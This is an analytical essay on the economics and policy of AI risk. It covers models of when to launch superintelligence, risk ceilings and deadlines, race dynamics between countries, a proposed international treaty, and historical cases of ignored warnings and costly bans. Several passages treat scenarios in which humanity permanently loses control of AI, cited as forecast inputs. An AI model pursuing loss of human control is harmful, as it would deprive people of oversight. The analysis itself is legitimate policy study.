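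### Extra wealth and extra years

Bostrom's high thresholds come mainly from longer lives. Many people expect AI to bring faster economic growth as well, and the economist Charles Jones has worked out how much risk that alone would justify. In the first model in Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of human extinction. People should continue for another year as long as

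δ × v ≤ g,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe. If v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, is 6, that risk is as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should continue for another year. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive is worth more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10, because the risk then offsets the whole gain.

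How soon they get there depends on γ, the measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer:

| γ | Consumption when people should stop | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v is 6 + ln c when γ is 1. It rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. When γ is 2, v is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when c is only 11/7, or about 1.57. People who soon have little use for more money should therefore stop much earlier.

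If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, another year brings a loss equivalent to 12 per cent of consumption and a gain of only 10 per cent. People should then stop at once, whichever of these values γ has. The threshold is 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent a year, where the loss equals the gain. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. With γ at 1, people should continue rapid growth for 40 years if the risk is 1 per cent but stop at once if it is 2 per cent, and nobody can currently estimate the risk of extinction precisely enough to tell these two levels apart.

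In a second model, Jones considers a single decision to use AI or never use it, with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With γ at 2, his formula gives these scores:

| Outcome | Score | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| AI with 10% growth | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI with unlimited consumption | 350 | 7.1% |
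| AI with 10% growth and half the death rate | 458 | 29% |

The highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the ratio of the score without AI to the score with it. For the last row, that is 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent. Unlimited wealth adds little, because consumption can improve a year of life only so much. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and each extra year is worth about as much as the others. Jones says longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change life expectancy.

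Someone who expects AI mainly to make rich countries richer should therefore accept only a small risk of extinction, while someone who expects it to lengthen lives greatly might accept a large one. The medical promise is thus the claim that most needs evidence. A developer who uses it to justify a large risk should have to show that AI would probably deliver the cures and that people could not get most of them more safely. Jones also compares using AI with never using it. If people could use it safely in twenty years, they would lose much less by refusing it today than the table suggests.

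### When future people count

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) took an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, and estimated that more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the surrounding galaxies. He still concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, a one-percentage-point better chance of reaching it would be worth ten million years of delay.

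Bostrom already noted in 2003 that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. The two papers are therefore consistent, and they reach such different conclusions mainly because they count different people.

A small model shows how much this matters. Bostrom's 2026 paper credits the basic idea to Damon Binder, who in 2021 weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that builds up while people wait. Suppose a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and this risk falls continuously at a rate of a tenth a year. Let h be the background hazard, the yearly chance that something else happens first and prevents a successful launch. If the only aim is to reach a successful launch, the chance of doing so after waiting t years is

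e^(−ht) × (1 − 0.2 × e^(−0.1t)).

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. On the impersonal view, h is the yearly risk that all of humanity is destroyed, which might be 0.1 per cent. For the average person alive today, h is the yearly risk of dying, about 2.5 per cent.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance of success, h = 0.1% | Chance of success, h = 2.5% |
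|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 7.4% | 92% | 72% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 96% | 47% |
| 60 | 0.05% | 94% | 22% |

Research initially reduces the launch risk by 2 percentage points a year. With an 80 per cent chance of success, that is a relative gain of 2/80, or 2.5 per cent. If the annual hazard h is also 2.5 per cent, the first gain from waiting only matches the loss and later gains are smaller, so the best wait is zero. If h is 1 per cent, the best wait is about 8 years. If h is 0.1 per cent, waiting helps until the launch risk has fallen to about 1 per cent, which takes 30 years.

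This model gives no value to life before the launch, and it treats all successful launches as equally good, however late they come. Bostrom's fuller model counts the years people live while they wait, which is one reason its best wait, with nearly the same inputs, is eight months instead of zero. The small model also assumes that someone controls the launch date, that a failure kills everyone, and that safety research keeps up its pace for decades. If progress stalled after ten years because researchers needed more advanced systems to study, the other twenty years of waiting would add danger without making the launch safer.

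### Future people, consent and other cures

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, finds Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom has published the calculation for existing people but postponed the one for future generations. He worries that policymakers will act on the first before the second appears. An introductory note to the online version of the paper does stress that other important factors would affect the best date. The note is clear enough for a careful reader, but the phrase "surgery, not roulette" is easier to remember.

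Häggström also argues that the paper misrepresents the people it does count, because many of them care about what happens to humanity after they die, while Bostrom considers only their concern for others who are alive now. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000, but he offers no survey to support this. People's behaviour gives mixed evidence, since governments plan nuclear waste storage centuries ahead but spend far more on their present citizens.

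Other critics have objected that Bostrom's simplest model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as a certainty that a random 97 per cent of people die, so long as survivors live for 1,400 years. In both cases the average person can expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years of life, slightly more than the present 40. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that his probability can stand for the expected share of people who die.

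Hardly anyone would agree to the second bargain, but the first is worse for anyone who cares even a little about future generations, because it would probably leave nobody alive to have children. A defender could answer that deliberately killing people is different from allowing a risky technology, and that the model only shows what would raise life expectancy. Anyone who gives the second answer concedes that 97 per cent is not a standard for deciding whether to launch. Jones's models also treat the death of 10 per cent of people as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, though he notes that many people would consider extinction worse.

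Häggström would require informed consent before a launch. He admits that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's comparison with surgery supports this demand, because surgeons normally ask the patient first. A launch would affect everyone, including people who had refused. Shue made the same objection to firing a revolver at a sleeping person, although in Bostrom's version the person is already slowly dying.

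A vote would not remove the problem of consent, because a majority that chose to wait would be deciding for people who could not survive the delay. Young and healthy voters might outnumber them. Still, Häggström's rule at least puts the burden of proof clearly on those who want to launch. They may not do so until they persuade most of humanity, and showing that average life expectancy would rise is not enough to do that.

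Critics also argue that people don't have to choose between superintelligence and dying at the usual age, because more limited AI systems, or medical research without them, might slow ageing first. Bostrom agrees that this could change the best launch date considerably. He calculates that if age-related decline fell by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would today. In the small model, cutting an individual's yearly risk of death from 2.5 to 0.25 per cent raises the best wait from zero to 21 years.

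Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although much depends on it. He doubts that AI short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take years to reach most of the world. But the same obstacles could delay the cures he expects from superintelligence, which he models as arriving at once.

Bostrom's models also include only two outcomes, death and a long, healthy life. Some critics fear that whoever controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death and would lower the acceptable risk. Bostrom mentions, however, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could tolerate a higher chance of building one.

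### Limiting both danger and delay

A government that worries about both catastrophe and delay may want to promise that AI will be neither too dangerous nor too late. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines two such promises, a risk ceiling that limits the chance of catastrophe in any month and a development deadline that limits how many months late any stage of AI development may arrive. Whether a government can keep both depends on how much danger each month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

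Gan illustrates the problem using a scenario based on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. There is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it along the way. The government caps the risk at about 5 per cent a month and allows 12 months of delay, so development may take up to 30 months.

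Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a lab gave safety research all its computing power, and the research were as productive as the scenario implies, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job would take 17.2 months, which is within the 30 months. But if the research were less than 57 per cent (17.2/30) as productive, no policy could keep both promises.

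Meeting this condition is not enough, because the lab also needs computing power to develop the AI. Gan proposes that the lab spend the first year only on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the same development work takes an eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half, and the lab can use the rest for safety research. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as the scenario implies. Between 57 and 69 per cent, Gan's results do not show whether any plan would work.

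At 69 per cent, the plan leaves about an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe. Customers get nothing from the lab for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received. If the government could rule out any productivity below the scenario's figure, seven and a half months of initial safety research would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4 per cent. Good evidence about safety research would therefore reduce what customers lose to caution. Officials who promise safety with little delay also bear a burden of proof, because their promise depends on how well that research works.

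If the officials misjudge how productive safety research will be, the type of rule determines whether the delay or the danger changes. A risk ceiling slows development until the system is safe enough. In the scenario, the delay grows from 12 months to 25 if safety research is half as productive as expected, and to 52 if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes how much computing power goes to each activity keeps development on schedule but lets the danger vary. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because a slower lab would operate each dangerous system for longer.

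Gan's results give only limited support to Bostrom's preference for a late pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its findings remain useful, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. The start is still the best time if research productivity triples as AI advances. A pause in the ninth month works better only if half of the earlier knowledge also becomes useless for later systems, and even then it leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

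The forecasters' 75 per cent is much higher than most estimates, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Using a lower figure does not change the productivity the promises require, provided the ceiling falls in proportion. A monthly ceiling can also allow a high total risk. If the risk stayed at the scenario's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent, slightly more than at full speed. The plan that starts with a year of safety research does much better because its risk stays well below the ceiling for most of that time. To guarantee a low total risk, a government would have to limit the total directly.

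## Restraint when rivals may go ahead

Calculations of when to launch a technology usually assume that one decision-maker controls the launch date. But a government that forbids superintelligence until somebody proves it safe can restrict only companies subject to its laws. If a foreign company builds it anyway, the cautious country faces the same danger and loses the benefits.

### Two countries and one disaster

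Suppose two countries can each build a technology or abstain. If either builds it, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each country 500, so each expects to lose 50. The technology is also worth 20, which a sole builder keeps and two builders split. One country's expected results are:

| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −50 |
| Build | 20 − 50 = −30 | 10 − 50 = −40 |

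Abstaining is better by 30 if the rival abstains, but building is better by 10 if the rival builds, because the danger then exists either way and a builder gets half the prize. Both countries would rather that nobody built, but neither gains by stopping alone if it expects the other to build. A burden of proof that binds only one country lowers that country's result from −40 to −50 and leaves the chance of disaster at 10 per cent.

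This assumes that a second builder adds no risk. Each extra percentage point of risk lowers each country's payoff by 5, so if the second builder adds more than two points, abstaining is best whatever the rival does. A second builder could add that much risk if the two projects make independent mistakes, or if competition leads both to skip tests.

A country that is unsure whether its rival will build can work out how likely that must be for building to be the better choice. If q is the probability that the rival builds, building is worth −30 − 10q and abstaining is worth −50q, so building is better only if q is above 75 per cent.

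If the technology is worth 60 instead of 20, building alone yields +10 and building together yields −20. Each country then does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Assurance that the other will hold back is enough when the prize is 20, but at 60 each country has a reason to build even with that assurance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing in this form before arguing against it.

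### When a larger disaster deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster may make no difference to a race. In the paper's model, two identical players are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task people can). The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. Otherwise both players lose D. Safety research raises π over time, but by less and less. Tan expects S to be near zero, because the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically.

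The player who deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

Players deploy once going first is better than coming second. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice. However large D is, they deploy when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values, where players deploy despite an expected loss, the "suicide region".

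Suppose the system has only a 40 per cent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10 and the loser gets nothing:

| Each player's loss in a disaster | Players deploy if the prize exceeds | Deployment has positive value if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 175 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 1,525 |

If the prize and the loss are both 100, the first player expects −30 and the second −60. If the loss rises to 1,000, they expect −570 and −600. Going first is better by 30 in both cases, so a larger loss only widens the range of prizes for which players take a bad gamble.

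Fear of disaster can even make developers deploy sooner. If a developer thinks its own system has a 40 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 30 per cent, going first seems to reduce the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, this reduces the expected loss by 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the developer would deploy for any prize, however small. Several developers can reason this way at once, even though they can't all have the safest system.

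The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. This assumption covers only the right-hand column of the two-country table. Tan accepts that the model describes a race already under way, and contrasts it with a RAND Corporation model of the choice made before a race begins, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

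Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let rivals watch and respond to each other. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady speed. There is danger only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's own profits by roughly 20 per cent and cuts its rival's by roughly 10 per cent, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. If the danger is the same however far ahead the AI gets, their formulas give these results:

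| Yearly risk while AI is ahead of safety | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 5–10% | Either racing or restraint |
| Above 10% | Restraint, but not all-out racing |

Here more danger makes restraint easier, because a leader who slows down removes the danger for as long as the follower is behind. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both firms do better under restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Restraint can also fail if AI is already so far ahead of safety research that waiting for the research to catch up would mean giving up too much.

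Secrecy makes cheating more attractive. If firms see each other's progress only when a system is released, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. With a discount rate of 15 per cent and a yearly risk of 7 per cent, restraint in the example lasts only if firms release systems within about 4.7 years of developing them. With a risk of 5.5 per cent, the limit is about one year. The model also assumes that unreleased systems do no harm, which may be too optimistic.

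The two models differ mainly in what one player's restraint achieves. Tan's model fits a final step that nobody can reverse and that leaves the loser with nothing, while Fudenberg and Koh's fits a long period in which rivals stay close and can see each other's progress. A government that expects the long period to lead to that kind of final step has a reason to seek an agreement early.

### Why emissions are different

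A country that cuts its emissions reduces future warming even if no other country cuts its own. Each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45°C of warming, so avoiding 10 billion tonnes prevents about 0.0045°C. If the country's lower demand makes fuel cheaper and other countries emit 2 billion tonnes more as a result, its cuts still prevent about 0.0036°C.

Each country is still tempted to leave emissions cuts to others, but its own cuts do some good even if the others refuse to make any. With the technology in the two-country table, one country's restraint prevents nothing unless the other also abstains. Reflecting sunlight is more like that technology than like emissions, because one country's flights could disrupt the monsoon no matter how many others refused to fly.

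### A verified agreement

If restraint works only when everyone joins in, the obvious remedy is a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and its main rules would be:

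| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training AI models | No run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations; runs above 10²² need approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Chips | Clusters more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, go to monitored sites |
| Research | No work on more capable general AI, more efficient training or better AI chips |
| Checks | Inspections, intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and asylum for whistleblowers |
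| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort |
| Withdrawal | A year's notice, during which the country gives up or disables its large clusters |

People could keep using existing models, and officials could exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The draft puts the burden of proof on developers by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree that their methods work, which could take decades.

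Detection looks feasible for large projects, because they need thousands of specialised chips. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. But better methods have cut the computing needed for a given level of AI ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips could achieve in about nine days what would take them two years today. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as chips.

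Research is much harder to police. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track, but admit that a handful of people with ordinary hardware might look for a different route to superintelligence. The inspection rules also have a gap, because inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of both the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would then have to rely on its spies.

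Even imperfect detection can deter cheating. In the two-country example with a prize of 60, a country that secretly builds alone expects to gain 10. If a country that was caught would be stopped and given a penalty of 90, a 10 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to remove that gain. But the penalty has to be credible. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but note that sanctions didn't stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would risk war between nuclear powers. Enforcement would therefore be strongest against weak states, while the two leading powers would comply mainly if each believed that superintelligence threatened its own survival.

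Critics may also fear the power the treaty would create. The United States and China would be the only initial members of its governing council, each with a veto, and together they could amend the treaty without other countries' agreement. Governments would monitor researchers as well as machines. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is coming soon and somebody can control it. If it is decades away, people would be under surveillance to prevent a danger that might not have arisen in that time.

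They concede that governments don't yet have the political will, and they propose proceeding in stages, starting with hotlines and shared information. Delay could make the draft obsolete, because once AI systems can do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing systems as well as how they train new ones. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

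In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for slower progress instead of a halt. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks rival governments would find it easiest to agree on a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, harder to agree on shared testing before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for AI that improves itself. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, which could shorten the time a firm can hide its progress.

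A slowdown may preserve the leader's advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. China called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Rivals who hold these suspicions are less likely to join a slowdown, though the suspicions don't show that slowing down is wrong.

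### "Others will do it anyway"

Developers often justify going ahead by saying that somebody else will if they don't. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race this way. This claim is a prediction about what rivals would do if the developer stopped, so the developer should have to support it with evidence.

Evidence that rivals are building isn't enough, because they may be building only in response. Suppose each country in the two-country example thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to build. Both estimates are above the 75 per cent threshold, so both countries build, and each takes the other's decision as proof that it was right. If both had estimated the likelihood at 70 per cent, neither would have built.

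There is some evidence that AI developers are in this position. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX all said that AI development should slow down, and the employees' statement says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Saying this is easier than acting on it, though, and ABC News points out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. These statements support seeking an agreement more than trusting one without checks.

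The argument from rivals is stronger when there are many of them. If ten developers each have an independent 13 per cent chance of building the technology, the chance that at least one does is about 75 per cent. An agreement between the two leading developers would leave much of the danger in place unless they could also stop the others.

Even if a rival is certain to build the technology, it might build it later. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. The value of such a delay depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. In the example with a prize of 20, abstaining becomes the better choice if the delay cuts the risk from the rival's technology from 10 per cent to below 8. That takes just over two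 years if research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, so a six-month delay isn't enough, but it takes only about four months if research halves the risk each year.

A developer may also claim that its rival would do more harm with the technology. Amodei writes that not building AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that when many actors can build powerful AI, the danger depends heavily on how they build it. This could justify a careful developer staying in the race, but only if its presence makes the outcome safer. Beyond showing that a rival exists, the developer would have to show that its systems are safer than its rivals' and that its own progress doesn't make them hurry.

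## What past warnings and bans show

Supporters of precaution cite hazards such as asbestos, which governments tolerated for decades after the first warnings, while opponents cite bans and delays that led to deaths or discouraged useful inventions. If one kind of mistake has done much more damage than the other, that is a reason to place the burden of proof where it makes that mistake less likely.

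### Warnings that governments ignored

The best-known collection of ignored warnings is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. For the first, the European Environment Agency chose 14 well-known hazards whose effects people understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, wrote about the ozone hole, which he had discovered. For the second volume, the agency took advice from its scientific committee, an advisory board and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of specialists in occupational and environmental health.

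Two of the cases have these dates:

| | Asbestos in Britain | Lead in petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898 | 1922 |
| First limited action | 1931, dust rules for some factory work | Mid-1920s, a ban on sales in New York State |
| Effective action | 1998–99, a complete ban | From the 1970s, a phase-out in the United States and then Europe |
| Delay | About 100 years | About 50 years or more |

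Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, warned that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. By 1930 a government survey had found lung disease in 66 per cent of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more. Parliament's 1931 rules led to only two prosecutions by 1968. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have had 34,000 fewer victims than the 52,600 expected if it had banned the material in 1965 instead of 1993.

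Adding lead to petrol made engines run more smoothly. When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public, the chemist who developed the additive replied that General Motors had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that an equally effective alcohol additive was available, and that for several decades the industry or scientists it paid did nearly all the research on leaded petrol. Algeria was the last country to stop selling the fuel, in 2021. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports a United Nations estimate that ending its use prevents 1.2 million early deaths a year.

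The histories of asbestos and leaded petrol support precaution less directly than they seem to. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer that is usually fatal within a year. The 34,000 Dutch victims therefore suffered because their government failed to act on evidence that would have met an ordinary standard of proof. A lower standard would have helped mainly in the earlier decades. Leaded petrol better shows what placing the burden of proof on the company could have achieved, since General Motors had no data to offer in 1922.

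### The search for false alarms

The agency's editors also looked for false alarms. They invited industry representatives to suggest examples for the first volume but found none suitable. Some representatives recommended an American publication with about 25 alleged false alarms, but they declined when the editors asked them to choose the strongest half dozen.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) made a more systematic search in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature, websites and interviews with experts, though most came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

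The full list is in a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. It divides as follows:

| Judgement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
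| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| The alarm was false | 4 | Saccharin |

American regulators made all four genuine mistakes. They required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it gave rats bladder cancer, by a mechanism that later turned out not to apply to people. They were slow to approve radiation for killing germs in food. In 1971 they had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, but it returned only mildly. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

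The vaccination programme did the most harm. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended it. They did so because a rare nerve disease was affecting about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths. The government's mistake was to use a medical product too widely, so the episode could also serve as an example of too little caution.

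Four out of 88 is a low figure partly because the review puts the burden of proof on whoever says that an alarm was false, so none of the 32 unsettled cases counts as a false alarm. If half of those turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms could rise to as many as 20. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the review also calls many risks real without evidence of harm. Cox says it sometimes treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts, or took the lack of a known safe dose as a sign of danger. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that false alarms are few.

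More fundamentally, a restriction can do more harm than good even when the risk is real. The review classes the pesticide DDT as a real risk, but that doesn't show whether restricting it prevented more deaths than it caused through malaria. The review also leaves out alarms that caused harm even though regulators didn't act on them. For example, many British parents refused the measles vaccine while health officials continued to recommend it.

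### Steel's argument for a counterweight

Daniel Steel uses this history to defend the precautionary principle. He argues that long and harmful delays have been common in environmental policy, while hasty rules that proved unnecessary have been rare. He concludes that a principle favouring protection would correct the existing bias towards delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the record of ignored warnings as a kind of "inductive evidence" for reforming how governments regulate risk.

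A plausible reason for the lean toward inaction is that, as the European Environment Agency observes, the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. A company that would have to install ventilation next year knows the price and can lobby against it, but the workers who will fall ill in 30 years don't yet know that they will be affected.

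Steel's argument depends on the recorded cases being typical of the decisions governments face, though it can hold even if some warnings were wrong. It would be much weaker if wrongly restricting a technology often did serious damage that nobody recorded.

### What bans and delays have cost

Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations after the accident at Fukushima in 2011 and burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people responded by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. The data cover Japan's 21 largest cities, where 28 per cent of the population lives (World Nuclear News, *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds*).

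*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 draft, estimated that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The abstract of the published version omits this comparison. A research brief of the same name puts the accident's toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. It adds that if the rest of the country responded as the cities did, deaths from higher prices would probably exceed that total within four years.

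That extrapolation is one weakness. Another is that the researchers had to separate the effect of prices from everything else that changed in Japan after the earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident. The comparison is also odd, because closing the other reactors could prevent only future accidents, not the one that had already happened. Correcting for this makes the shutdown look worse on the brief's figures. If higher prices killed as many people every four years as the accident did, the shutdown would have saved lives only if it prevented another Fukushima at least every four years. A defender of the shutdown would have to argue that the next accident could have been far deadlier.

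Germany responded to Fukushima by closing more than half of its nuclear capacity. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power station records and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. They put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly from deaths caused by air pollution. Their 2019 draft had put it at about $12 billion a year, and World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out* reported the draft's figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year.

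The change between versions indicates how much the result depends on modelling, and the total also depends on the money value placed on each death. But even the lower figure is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. If a major accident cost €300 billion, the closures would have to prevent at least one every 100 years to justify €3 billion a year, and one every 38 years to justify €8 billion. All the world's reactors together have had two accidents of the most serious kind, at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

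The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying a genetically modified crop concerns Golden Rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill children. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) calculated that India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade because of the delay. For the delay to have been worthwhile, the government would have had to see costs of at least $199 million a year in approving the rice. These figures assume that the rice was ready for farmers to grow in the early 2000s. But breeders were still struggling to match the yields of ordinary varieties more than ten years later, so regulation and opposition to the rice can't have caused all of that loss.

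Fear of liability can discourage inventions without any ban. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo (2022), who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after companies that supplied plastics to implant makers faced a possible extension of product liability. They compared implants with other medical devices that did not face this threat, which makes it more likely that the threat caused the fall. But patents are a poor measure of what patients lost, because many patented devices never reach a patient and some of the missing implants might have been dangerous.

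Hansen and Tickner are more optimistic about how regulation affects invention. They note that the saccharin scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and that the swine flu mistake led to a national system for tracking disease. This is consistent with the fall in implant patents, because a rule against one product creates a market for its competitors, while the threat of liability for every implant gives companies a reason to work on something else.

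### Why both histories can be accurate

Researchers can trace the victims of a harmful product more easily than the people who would have been saved by a product they didn't have. When doctors in South Africa investigated 47 cases of mesothelioma in the 1950s, they found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. Nobody can make a similar list of the Indian children whom Golden Rice would have saved, or of patients who died because nobody had invented the implant they needed. Researchers can only estimate these losses, and the estimates depend on assumptions about what would have happened if the product had been available.

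This is compatible with the European Environment Agency's point about tangible costs, because the two apply at different times and to different people. Before a decision, a company can easily calculate what a restriction would cost it, but nobody knows who the future victims will be. Decades later, doctors can count the victims, but nobody can observe the benefits that customers never received. Officials may therefore be too slow to act against a danger, and historians may still overlook much of what people lost because of restrictions.

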